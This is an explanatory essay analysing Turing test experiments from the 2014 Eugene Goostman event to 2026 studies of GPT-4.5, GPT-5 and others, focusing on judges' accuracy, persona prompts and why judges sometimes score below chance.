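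One joke doesn't explain why all six judges failed to recognise Warwick as human. If each judge had a 23% chance of failing, the rate for the people paired with Eugene Goostman in 2014, all six would fail less than once in 5,000 runs. Something about the way Warwick talked must have made him harder to recognise than most people. He was an unusual witness, since he had organised the event and knew how the programs talked. Warwick, Shah and the philosopher James Moor examined his case in more detail in *Some Implications of a Sample of Practical Turing Tests* (2013).

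Differences in knowledge led judges to mistake humans for machines in other conversations at Bletchley Park. A teenage judge talked about music with a man who mentioned several bands and then *Ghost in the Shell*, a Japanese animated film. She called him a machine, which Warwick and Shah put down to a generation gap. Another judge opened with the single word "pastasciutta", an Italian word for pasta, and asked whether anything in it was familiar. The hidden human replied that they couldn't see any sexual aspect, which makes sense only in an old meaning of "familiar" that the judge apparently didn't know. The judge decided that the human was definitely a machine.

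### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

The largest of these events took place at the Royal Society on 6 and 7 June 2014. Each of 30 judges played a five-minute game against each of five programs, for a total of 150 games. Warwick and Shah (2015) report in *Can machines think?* that judges failed to identify Eugene Goostman as a machine in 33% of its games. The rate was 27% for Elbot, 20% for JFred, 13% for Ultra Hal and 7% for Cleverbot. Across all five programs, it was 20%.

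Eugene's 33% counts the ten judges who did not call it a machine. Six of them called it human and four said they were unsure, so news reports were wrong to take the figure to mean that a third of the judges believed it was human. The count of six is also somewhat uncertain, because two accounts of one game differ. *Can machines think?* reports that the judge called both witnesses human, while Warwick and Shah's account in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* reports that the same judge was unsure about both.

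The table counts the 30 games by both verdicts, following *Can machines think?*

| Verdict on Eugene | Human called human | Human called machine | Unsure about the human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 17 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Human | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

Judges mistook Eugene for a person six times (the ELIZA effect) and the person paired with it for a machine five times (the confederate effect). Only 17 of the 30 judges labelled both witnesses correctly. Although every judge knew that each game had one human and one machine, four called both witnesses human and two called both of them machines.

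The judges did much better than guessing, even in the games that made Eugene famous. If "unsure" counts as not "human", they called people human 77% of the time and Eugene human 20% of the time, which gives a d' of about 1.6.

The results in the table can also be roughly compared with those of recent experiments, in which judges have to pick one witness as the human. The judges' verdicts favoured Eugene over the person in three games, favoured the person in 20, and were the same for both in seven. If a coin toss had settled those seven, Eugene's win rate would have been about 22%, close to ELIZA's 23% in Jones and Bergen's later five-minute studies.

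### Was it a pass?

Warwick and Shah's claim that Eugene passed is weak even if Turing meant his 30% as a pass mark. Eugene was judged only 30 times, so the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 19% to 51%. A program that fooled a quarter of judges in the long run would still fool at least 10 out of 30 about one time in five. Five programs competed, so the chance that at least one would reach that score by luck was higher.

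In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015), Warwick and Shah argue that a dozen or so judges are enough, rather than hundreds, because Turing spoke of a jury. That may be enough to hold a contest, but the confidence interval shows that even 30 judges can't establish that a program's true score is above 30%.

Eugene's score also depends on the "unsure" verdicts, and falls to 20% without them. Warwick and Shah reply that Turing wrote about judges making the "right identification", and that a judge who is unsure hasn't made one. They consider their count strict because it leaves out three judges who identified Eugene as a machine but failed to identify the person. Including those three would raise the score to 43%.

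This way of scoring can also raise a program's score when it breaks down. In one game in 2014, a technical fault kept Cleverbot silent for the full five minutes. The judge marked it "unsure", which counted in the program's favour. Warwick told Live Science that whenever a program went silent like this, the judge was unable to say it was a machine. Warwick and Shah accept that a switched-off computer could in principle pass the test. No judge called Cleverbot human in 2014, so its 7% score came from two "unsure" verdicts, at least one of which was for a silent game.

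Critics also objected that Eugene's programmers had made it a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge, much as whimsy had excused Weintraub's program. Warwick and Shah answer that a program needs a character of some kind, and that in most of the ten successful games Eugene never revealed the basis of its character. But four of the six judges who called it human marked it as a non-native speaker of English, so they had found a human explanation for its odd sentences even without the full story.

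Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, said the test had not been passed because human-level AI was still a long way off, and that Turing would have required much longer conversations to show that level of ability. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that Turing had in mind a flexible intelligence that could master a vast range of tasks. Warwick and Shah reply that Turing never presented the game as a test of human-level intelligence, and that five minutes is the only duration he gave. They also complain about critics who chatted with a program online, already knowing what it was, and then declared it obviously a program.

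Warwick and Shah's complaint about the online chats is fair, because the critics who chatted with Eugene online never had to decide whether they were talking to a person or a machine. But Warwick and Shah also describe the pass as success at conversation over a short period, and by that description it shows little. Weintraub's program had already fooled half of its judges in 1991, so Eugene can claim to be first only because its judges could talk about anything.

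### Explaining the mistakes afterwards

Warwick and Shah examined the ten games in which judges failed to identify Eugene to find out what had misled them. They conclude that having a character, asking the judge questions and making an occasional spelling mistake helped the program. These habits may well have helped, but Eugene presumably also had them in the other 20 games, where judges recognised it as a machine. To find out which habits matter, researchers would need to compare the two sets of games. Shieber had already warned in 1994 that it is easy to invent satisfying explanations for mistakes after the event.

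Humour shows how such explanations can go wrong. In one 2014 game, a judge asked a hidden woman how many left hands she had, and she said she had as many left hands as right. The judge called her a machine, and Warwick and Shah comment that judges tend to associate humour with machines. Yet at Bletchley Park, a judge was certain that a program was human after it told a joke about a robot visiting the doctor. Another judge there correctly identified a hidden human who claimed to be the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, and Warwick and Shah suggest that this joke helped.

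At the Royal Society, one judge took Elbot, which has the personality of a robot, for a person. Elbot had told the judge that it was honoured "to be greeted by a human" and remarked that humans had made the judge too. Perhaps the judge expected a machine to hide what it was, and so took Elbot's openness for a human joke. In the same game, the judge asked the hidden man what jam would come in if the world ran out of glass. He replied that there were Bob Marley records with jam in, and the judge took him for a machine.

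Warwick and Shah also point out that this judge sent six messages to Elbot and only three to the man. Programs answered quickly, while people had to read, think and type, so a judge often learned less about the person in the five minutes available. The woman who described her exam results to another judge took 83 seconds to write her main answer, and Eugene replied to the same judge twice in that time. In the ten games where Eugene avoided detection, its conversations were on average much longer than those with the humans beside it.

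Anyone can check this explanation against the timings without guessing what a judge was thinking. It also suggests why people did so badly in these contests. A short, slow conversation gives a person little chance to show that they are human, and a few dull or puzzling replies can make up most of what the judge sees. These judges seem to have paid more attention to what the programs wrote than to how quickly they wrote it, although fast replies could also have given the programs away.

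## How well judges do against language models

At the 2014 event in London, judges recognised even the most successful program in two out of three games. Language models are harder to identify because they can answer almost any question fluently and follow instructions about how to sound. But judges' accuracy against them varies widely. In three-party tests of OpenAI models alone, it has ranged from 27% to 97%.

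### Two-party tests in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs put a two-party test online as a game. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that players gave more than 10 million verdicts in the first month. Each chat lasted two minutes. Players and their partners took turns sending messages of up to 100 characters, with 20 seconds to write each one, so each side usually sent four or five. The machines ran on several language models, including GPT-4, and each had a persona prompt with a name, a job and a home town. AI21 also gave them local news and weather, and programmed some to leave the chat if a player wrote something offensive.

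Players were right in 68% of games. They recognised 73% of the people and 60% of the machines, which gives a d' of about 0.87 and a slight bias towards "human". These percentages imply that roughly 60% of the partners were people, so always answering "human" would have been right in about 60% of games.

Jannai and colleagues compare the 68% with Turing's forecast that judges would be right at most 70% of the time, but note that he allowed five minutes and they allowed two. His forecast was also for a three-party test, in which the players' d' of 0.87 corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%. By that measure the players did slightly better than he forecast, despite having less time.

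The game does not reliably show how often judges mistake people for machines. Every player was both judge and witness, and Jannai and colleagues found that many imitated a bot for fun, so some of the people judged to be machines had been trying to be mistaken for one. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen add that the game had no weak program for comparison, so nobody can tell how many players were careless.

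Jones and Bergen's public test allowed five minutes and kept the roles of judge and witness separate. In the 4,730 games they analysed, judges called people human 66% of the time and ELIZA 22%. GPT-4 did best with a prompt describing a sassy young person who types carelessly, and judges called that version human in 50% of games.

Jones and Bergen then adapted this prompt for a controlled experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group served as hidden humans. The other four were judges, and each judge had one five-minute conversation with a person, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one witness faced much better judges than another.

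In Jones and Bergen's study, judges called the real people human 67% of the time, GPT-4 54%, GPT-3.5 50% and ELIZA 22%. The difference between the real people and GPT-4 was significant, so judges as a group could tell the two apart, though not well. The paper's title goes too far in claiming that people cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human. Jones and Bergen based that claim on finding no significant difference between GPT-4's 54% and a 50% baseline.

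The published version of the study, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), adds an experiment in which undergraduates judged GPT-4o, a newer model given the same prompt. They called it human 77% of the time and called people human 71% of the time.

The table converts these results into the accuracy that the same sensitivity would produce in a three-party test.

| Machine witness | Judges called the machine human | Judges called people human | d' | Equivalent three-party accuracy |
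|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human or Not?*, all machines | 40% | 73% | 0.87 | 73% |
| GPT-4, best prompt, public test | 50% | 66% | 0.42 | 62% |
| GPT-4, controlled experiment | 54% | 67% | 0.34 | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, controlled experiment | 50% | 67% | 0.44 | 62% |
| ELIZA, controlled experiment | 22% | 67% | 1.21 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, undergraduates | 77% | 71% | −0.19 | 45% |

The results for ELIZA provide a rough check on the conversion. Converting its two-party result gives an expected accuracy of 80%, and judges in Jones and Bergen's later three-party games were 77% accurate against it.

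### Three-party tests of GPT-4

The first three-party tests of language models gave very different results. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, examines a small experiment by Restrepo Echavarría in which judges told ChatGPT-4 from the human in nine games out of ten. Judges who were only guessing would do that well about 1% of the time, so these judges could almost certainly recognise the machine to some extent. Their accuracy is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to nearly 100%. Giunti argues that so little data doesn't fully justify the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test, and defends two-party tests as a valid alternative.

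In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) reported a larger experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, designed to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible. They set no time limit because they read Turing's five minutes as part of a prediction. They excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments because Turing had asked for non-expert judges. Each judge sat alone with two laptops, one for each witness, and gave a verdict by sticking a labelled note on each laptop.

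Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo in 37 games, which lasted a median of 12 minutes, and only one judge mistook it for the human. The judges were thus 97% accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to nearly 100%. The team also ran 37 games between a man and a woman, because Copeland reads Turing as using such games to set the standard, but fooling one judge in 37 would fall short of almost any standard.

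Temtsin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4-Turbo, one of the most advanced models of the time, could not pass a rigorous test. They suspect that earlier successes came from the persona, and point out that the slangy young character in Jones and Bergen's prompt resembles Eugene Goostman, a chatbot presented as a 13-year-old. But their own prompt also gave the model a persona, a student at the university who answered in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and seldom asked a question. It also asked for frequent grammatical errors, which fit poorly with formal language. Their result shows that judges could recognise GPT-4-Turbo when it used this persona, which may have been a poor choice.

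### Jones and Bergen's five-minute games

The three-party experiments that Jones and Bergen published in May 2026 used newer models and a persona prompt. Jones and Bergen first tested 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who participated for course credit and were 21 on average. They then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, who were 39 on average.

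The software assigned the roles at random. Over four rounds as judge, a participant met a machine from each of four groups:

- OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt
- Meta's Llama-3.1 with the persona prompt
- one of those two models with the plain prompt
- a weaker program for comparison, either ELIZA or GPT-4o with the plain prompt

Under this arrangement, a judge talked to GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt only once, so a few gullible judges could not account for many of the times it was mistaken for a person.

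The table gives each machine's win rate and the judges' accuracy. "Above" and "below" mark accuracies that differ significantly from 50%.

| Machine witness | Win rate | Judges' accuracy | Undergraduates' accuracy | Online participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 73% | 27% | 31% (below) | 24% (below) |
| Llama-3.1, persona prompt | 56% | 44% | 55% | 35% (below) |
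| Llama-3.1, plain prompt | 38% | 62% | 74% (above) | 53% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 36% | 64% | 72% (above) | 58% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 82% (above) | 73% (above) |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 21% | 79% | 83% (above) | 75% (above) |

Judges facing GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt would have been right almost twice as often by tossing a coin. Their accuracy over 254 games had a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 33%. Both groups of judges did significantly worse than guessing, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual group.

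Llama's 56% win rate combines two groups of judges with different results. UC San Diego's account of the research, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, describes that rate as statistically indistinguishable from the humans' rate. This fits the undergraduates' verdicts, but the online participants picked Llama over the real person in nearly two-thirds of games. The undergraduates were more accurate against all six machines.

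### What a persona prompt changes

Jones and Bergen's judges recognised GPT-4.5 as a machine in 64% of games when it had the plain prompt and 27% when it had the persona prompt. For Llama, the figures were 62% and 44%. Judges met randomly chosen machines in random order, so differences between judges are an unlikely explanation. Each model was also the same under both prompts, so the prompts must have caused most of the difference.

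Although the plain prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human, GPT-4.5 with this prompt did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Bergen says in the university's account that language models "have the ability to appear human-like" but may be less able to work out what it takes to appear human.

In Jones and Bergen's earlier public test, changing GPT-4's prompt alone greatly changed judges' verdicts. Judges called it human in 6% of games with the worst prompt and 50% with the best. Given how often the same judges called people human, these rates correspond to three-party accuracies of about 92% and 62%. The 92% figure is very uncertain, because the website favoured witnesses that were doing well and the worst prompt was used in only 18 games. But another prompt, used in 35 games, had a pass rate of 17%, which still corresponds to a three-party accuracy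 of about 83%.

Most of these prompts differed in many ways at once, but in three comparisons Jones and Bergen changed only the number of spelling and grammar mistakes the prompt asked for. The version that asked for more mistakes had the higher pass rate each time, and the best prompt's pass rate fell from 50% to 35% when it asked for fewer. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how unpredictable a model's wording is. Lowering it cut the best prompt's pass rate from 50% to 30%, but temperature had no consistent effect across prompts.

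If a model needs a persona to succeed, perhaps the person who wrote the persona deserves the credit for fooling the judges. Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. Who deserves the credit matters for deciding how clever the model is, but much less for deciding how reliable the judges are, since they see the same messages either way. But judges have no single accuracy against GPT-4.5. They were right 64% of the time without the persona and 27% of the time with it, although they never saw the page of text that described it.

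### Whether more time helps

In the five-minute games, judges could stop as soon as they had decided. Those who talked longer were more accurate against Llama and less accurate against ELIZA. These patterns are hard to interpret because a judge who spots the machine immediately has no reason to continue, while an unsure judge may use all the time available.

Jones and Bergen's 2025 preprint contained only the five-minute games. For the published paper, they added an experiment in which every game had to last the full 15 minutes. In it, 205 participants from Prolific played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation, compared with eight in the five-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead.

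Judges correctly picked the human in 41% of games against GPT-5, 44% against Llama and 83% against ELIZA, and picked the machine in the rest. GPT-5 and Llama both had the persona prompt. Judges did clearly better than guessing against ELIZA, but their accuracy against Llama did not differ significantly from guessing. For GPT-5 the difference was borderline, with a p-value of 0.05 after correcting for multiple tests.

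Longer conversations may have helped judges, although Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not produce their earlier findings. In games with people from Prolific, judges' accuracy rose from 35% with five minutes to 44% with 15 against Llama with the persona prompt, and from 73% to 83% against ELIZA. As Jones and Bergen point out, accuracy in the longer games still did not exceed 50% against either language model.

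Neither increase is statistically significant by itself, but together they suggest an improvement of about ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 18. Different people took part in the two experiments, months apart, so the improvement may have some other cause. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be harder for the machines.

### Why the early three-party results were so different

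Temtsin and colleagues' judges were right 97% of the time against GPT-4-Turbo, while Jones and Bergen's were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt. Better models can't explain all of this gap. Jones and Bergen's judges recognised GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4-Turbo, in 79% of games when it had the plain prompt. Judges in the two-party experiment were already poor at recognising GPT-4 with a persona prompt, and their sensitivity was equivalent to about 60% accuracy in a three-party test.

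Prompts could explain more. Judging by the public test, replacing a bad prompt with a good one can reduce how often judges catch GPT-4 from about nine times in ten to about six in ten. Temtsin and colleagues' formal, unquestioning student has little in common with the characters that did well in the public test.

The judges at Canterbury also had more time. Temtsin and colleagues found no sign that game length affected accuracy, but the judges made only one mistake in the 37 games against the machine, so an effect would have been hard to detect. If Jones and Bergen's longer games are a fair guide, the extra minutes raised accuracy by perhaps ten percentage points.

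The judges or their surroundings probably mattered as well. Jones and Bergen's judges recognised ELIZA in only 77% of games. The Canterbury judges did much better against a far more fluent machine, and a weak prompt can't explain the difference. Each of them played in a supervised laboratory with no time limit, so they may have taken more care.

The machine's timing may also have helped the judges. Temtsin and colleagues prompted GPT-4-Turbo to pause before answering, as a person would, but a language model can't do this by itself because the software around it controls when each message is sent. If that software added no delay, judges could have recognized the machine by its speed. Running the persona prompt in the Canterbury laboratory, or the formal prompt on Jones and Bergen's website, would show how much of the gap each difference explains.

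### Groups, voices and friends

Other experiments in 2026 used different formats. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, the Finnish judges compared written answers and were right about half the time. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) tested 17 people and 19 machines in group chats. Participants chatted in groups of four for three minutes, then each named the humans in their group without knowing how many there were. The machines used small models that anyone can download, the largest about a twentieth of the size of Jones and Bergen's Llama. The machines' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's.

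The human judges' accuracy was 72%. Di Maio and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 12.5%, reasoning that an answer counted as correct only if it named every human and no machine, which is one of eight possible answers. Their other figures make this comparison doubtful. Half of the participants judges named as human were machines, and judges identified only 66% of the real humans. The paper also gives a separate accuracy for each model, which suggests that the 72% is the share of correct verdicts on individual participants.

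If it does, the judges could have reached 72% by calling everyone a machine. When half of all "human" verdicts are wrong, judges call as many machines human as they correctly identify humans. Adding the humans they mistook for machines makes their total mistakes equal to the number of humans, which is also how many mistakes they would make by calling everyone a machine. The judges still had some ability, since on this reading their d' was about 1.1. That is better than people managed against GPT-4 with a persona prompt, as expected with smaller models and no limit on how much they wrote.

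Telling people from machines is still difficult when judges can hear the witnesses. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used speech instead of text, people classified 73% of dialogues correctly. They recognised 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine, but 70% of those between two people.

Judges might do better if the machine had to imitate someone they knew. *Who are you?* describes a system that used ten years of one researcher's private messages to imitate that researcher in a chat. Twenty friends and colleagues each talked to the researcher and an impersonator in the same chat room for up to ten minutes. They had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, which kept them from simply asking about shared memories.

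The friends picked the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, or 65%. In ten other rounds, the system and a human friend both posed as the researcher, and judges chose the system seven times. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but the experiment was too small to show that friends can't tell the researcher from the system. The 95% confidence interval for the 65% runs from about 41% to 85%. Even if friends were right 75% of the time on average, about 40% of 20-round experiments would find no significant difference from chance.

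## What it means when judges do worse than chance

When GPT-4.5 had a persona prompt, judges picked the real person in only 27% of games. Judges with no ability to tell people from machines should score about 50%. A lower score can come from bad luck, from a preference for one of the two answers, or from judges noticing real differences between the two but misinterpreting them.

### Bad luck in a single judge

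Suppose a judge sees five pairs, each with one person and one machine, and guesses at random every time. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of right and wrong verdicts, one has no right verdicts and five have exactly one, so the judge gets at most one right in 6 cases out of 32, or 19% of the time. A panel of 30 guessers should contain five or six such judges, and there is a 61% chance that at least one of the 30 will be wrong about all five pairs.

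A good judge can also score below chance through bad luck. Someone who is right 70% of the time in the long run will get two or fewer of five pairs right 16% of the time, so five pairs are too few to separate good judges from bad ones.

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, each participant judged at most four pairs. Someone guessing would get all four wrong one time in 16, so even the worst possible record could not show that a particular person was below chance. The evidence that judges did worse than chance comes from combining many people's verdicts.

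Researchers need many verdicts from one judge to show that the judge truly does worse than chance. A guesser gets five or fewer right out of 20 only about 2% of the time, so such a score would be fairly convincing if the researchers had decided in advance to study that judge. It would be much weaker evidence if they had tested 30 judges and picked out the worst, because at least one of 30 guessers would do that badly 47% of the time. With 30 judges, three or fewer right out of 20 is a more sensible threshold, because at least one guesser would score that low only about 4% of the time.

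A better check is to predict that most of the worst judges' verdicts will be wrong again, then give them new games. If they were merely unlucky the first time, they will now score about 50%. A judge whose true accuracy is 30% would need about 50 new games for a roughly 80% chance of a statistically significant result. These games should also have new witnesses, because a judge who has already mistaken a particular machine for a person may repeat the mistake in every later verdict on it, and those verdicts are not separate tests.

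### A preference for one answer

In a two-party test, judges who tend to answer "human" can score below 50% on machines even if they have some ability to tell machines from people. In the controlled experiment that Jones and Bergen reported in 2024, judges were right about GPT-4 only 46% of the time but about real people 67% of the time. They answered "human" more often for people (67%) than for GPT-4 (54%), so their d', a measure of how well they told the two apart, was positive, although the 46% alone might suggest that they did worse than guessing.

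The undergraduates who later judged GPT-4o correctly identified it as a machine in only 23% of games. Their sensitivity (d') was slightly negative, at −0.19, but they had a strong bias towards answering "human" (c = −0.65). Unbiased judges with the same sensitivity would have identified GPT-4o correctly 46% of the time, so bias accounts for about 23 of the 27 percentage points by which these judges fell short of 50%.

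The undergraduates' 23% is much weaker evidence that judges misread the machine than the 27% against GPT-4.5, even though it is lower. The 27% comes from a three-party test, where judges cannot be biased towards answering "human". If the machine was equally likely to be on either side of the screen, a preference for one side would only have brought accuracy closer to 50%.

Bias can also lower a judge's overall accuracy when the witnesses are mostly of one kind. Language models acting as judges in Di Maio and colleagues' group chats were right in 46.9% of verdicts, which the researchers attribute to a tendency to overuse the label "human". The human judges' results suggest that only about 28% of the participants they assessed were people. If the models judged a similar mix, calling everyone human would have made them right only 28% of the time, so 46.9% is compatible with some ability to tell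 people from machines.

### Signs that point the wrong way

If neither luck nor bias can explain a low score, the judges must be responding to a real difference between people and machines but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Inverting the formula for three-party accuracy shows how strongly they respond. For an accuracy of 27%, z is about −0.61, and multiplying by √2 gives a d' of about −0.87. A negative d' means that the two bell curves have changed places, so the machine seems more human than the people on average. Reversing these judges' verdicts would give an accuracy of 73%.

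The same judges were right in 77% of games against ELIZA, a d' of about 1.03. They therefore separated GPT-4.5 from real people almost as sharply as they separated ELIZA from real people, except that they usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human.

Careless judging can only have made this effect look smaller, because random verdicts pull accuracy towards 50%. If a quarter of the verdicts on GPT-4.5 were random, the remaining verdicts were right only 19% of the time. But the result doesn't show that all judges were equally likely to be wrong. Each judge met GPT-4.5 only once, so it's possible that a fifth of them could recognise it reliably and the rest were right less than 10% of the time.

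Jones and Bergen explain the result by saying that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people or AI systems behave. A machine can fit a judge's idea of a person better than a real person does. Some people also fit that idea better than others, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the hidden humans might have done as well as the model if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. That would be a fairer contest, since only the model was given a character to play.

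In two games from the 2024 experiment, judges drew opposite conclusions from slow replies. One judge was 100% confident that GPT-4 was a person, partly because it took a while to look up Addis Ababa. The other was 100% confident that a real person was a machine, partly because the replies were slow. Jones and Bergen had programmed the delay in GPT-4's replies.

Judges can misread signs even when their overall score is close to 50%. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), people who judged finished conversations were right 48.6% of the time. But they called the most successful version of GPT-4 human 78% of the time and real people human only 58%. These rates give a d' of −0.57 for that version, a clear preference for the machine that can't be seen in the overall score.

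*Beyond pass or fail* distinguishes cases where the text contains no useful difference from cases where the judge fails to use one. In its clearest example of misreading, the judge was GPT-4, whose own answers were usually longer than people's. When asked to pick out the machine's answer, GPT-4 correctly treated length as a sign of a machine. When asked to pick out the human's answer, it treated length as a sign of a human. It seems to have had some tendency to choose the longer answer whatever the question was. Its accuracy in the second task was roughly 30%, much worse than guessing, because it misread a difference that it could have used to do well.

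Human judges in the same study used answer length correctly against GPT-4, but kept giving it weight against GPT-5, whose answers were not longer than people's. This mistake is less harmful because a sign that has stopped distinguishing people from machines adds noise to a judge's verdicts, which pushes accuracy towards 50%. Accuracy is pushed below 50% only when the sign favours the wrong witness.

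Spelling mistakes can go from being a sign of a human to being a sign of a machine. They were a reliable sign of a human in *Beyond pass or fail*, where nobody had told the models to imitate people, but a persona prompt can include instructions to make them.

### How everyday Finnish misled judges

The reasons judges gave in the Finnish experiment show in detail how signs misled them. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance. Finnish is a small part of the text language models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In earlier imitation games between human groups, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

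Of the 66 people who registered, 36 completed the experiment. Registrants were 37 years old on average, and 83% used language models at least once a month. Participants played from home with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The machine was ChatGPT 5.2.

To limit their own influence, the researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt for the persona. The suggested prompt described a relaxed Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who uses everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, sometimes forgets details, and avoids lists and balanced arguments. The researchers added one instruction, to write an answer about as long as the human's. This kept judges from using length as a clue, which *Cultural Competence in Context* acknowledges may have helped the model.

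The final verdicts split almost evenly, with 17 right and 16 wrong. In the 178 rounds of questions before them, judges were right in 66, wrong in 70 and undecided in 42, which gives an identification ratio of −0.02.

The researchers then classified the rounds by the main reason for the judge's verdict. A round with a question about childhood, for example, counted as a language round if the judge decided by the grammar of the answers.

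| Basis of the verdict | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | +0.14 |
| Language style, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Technical limits that the judge believed language models to have | 24 | +0.29 |
| Signs of a body and physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

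These ratios imply that judges who relied on language style gave about 20 more wrong verdicts than right ones. In the other rounds, right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by about 16. The two differences nearly cancel out, so the overall result looks like guessing partly because some judges followed a misleading sign.

Much of the error came from judges taking everyday Finnish as a sign of the human. Sixteen judges mentioned it in 23 rounds and interpreted it this way every time. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. Someone guessing at random in the 17 decided rounds would get two or fewer right about once in 850 attempts. That calculation assumes the verdicts were independent, which is not entirely true, but the pattern is so strong that luck is an unlikely explanation.

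In one example, a judge asked what advice the respondents would give their 10-year-old selves. One said not to worry so much about what others think, and the other said to start exercising earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form that the researchers translate as "gonna". The content might have been a more useful clue, since the second answer was more specific and odder.

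The judges relied on language style, which had been the most accurate basis for a verdict in earlier imitation games between human groups. Outsiders in those games gave themselves away when they tried to write like insiders. The same rule favours the model over the human when the model can write colloquial Finnish and is instructed to do so.

The positive results are less secure than the negative one. The statistical tests in *Cultural Competence in Context* compare each basis for a verdict with all the other rounds, so the poor results in rounds judged on language make the other bases look better. By that test, signs of a personal self helped significantly (p = 0.043), while technical limits fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). Neither ratio is clearly above zero when tested by itself. The +0.29 for technical limits amounts to seven more right verdicts than wrong ones in 24 rounds.

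The 178 rounds also amount to fewer than 178 independent judgements, because each judge questioned the same two respondents throughout and one early mistake could produce a series of wrong verdicts. Classifying the reasons also involved judgement, and the two researchers initially disagreed about 69 of the rounds before settling them by discussion.

### What judges ask and what they notice

Judges in the five-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran in English seemed to have a similar interest in style. In 61% of games, judges made small talk about the witnesses' daily lives or personal details. In 50% they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked directly whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12% of games, although Turing's sample questions included arithmetic and chess.

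Language style was also the most common kind of reason judges gave for a verdict, at 27%. Another 23% of reasons concerned the flow of the conversation, for example that it went more smoothly with one witness or that the other kept avoiding questions. Many judges said only that they could tell, or that it felt right.

The less common approaches tended to be more successful. Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to make the model abandon its instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least successful. Jones and Bergen point out that a model has learned from a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love, so these may be easy for it to imitate.

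Verdicts were most accurate when judges cited how a witness handled questions or what it didn't know. One judge noticed that a witness always answered with another question. Another judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something "that any AI should know". A model has usually been trained on far more text than any person has read, so its answers have to leave out some of that knowledge to seem human. But this sign could fail in the same way as spelling mistakes, because a model can be prompted to seem ignorant. The prompt given to GPT-4 in 2024 described a character who was bad at maths and happy to admit not knowing things.

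These figures don't show that judges would improve if they copied the successful approaches. Jones and Bergen warn that skilled judges may have been more likely to use them. With every approach but one, the undergraduates did better than the online participants who used it, which suggests that the choice of approach was not the main reason for their advantage. Judges also chose what to type after seeing some replies. A judge who has already recognised ELIZA may start typing nonsense for fun, and the correct verdict will then be counted as a success for typing nonsense.

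The 2024 experiment gives another reason for caution. Its judges were right in about 60% of games overall, but in 75% of those where they asked about human experiences, a subject that did poorly in the later games. They were right in 78% of games where they asked about logic or maths, and in 80% of those where they accused the witness of being a machine, though Jones and Bergen note that judges may make the accusation because they have already recognised the machine. The reversal could have several causes, because the two experiments used different models and different forms of the test, and each type of question appeared in only some of the games. Researchers would have to assign questions to judges at random to find out which ones work.

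The same quality could lead judges to opposite verdicts. In 2024, an informal tone was among the most common reasons judges gave for calling a witness human, but being too informal was among the most common reasons for calling one a machine. A persona prompt therefore has to make the model sound informal without overdoing it. The 2024 prompt asked for slang and spelling mistakes but told the model not to overuse them, especially at the start.

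### Whether confident judges are right

In 2024, judges who called GPT-4 human were 73% confident on average. Jones and Bergen take this as evidence that these judges weren't choosing at random. That is reasonable, but judges can be just as confident when they misread a cue as when they read it correctly.

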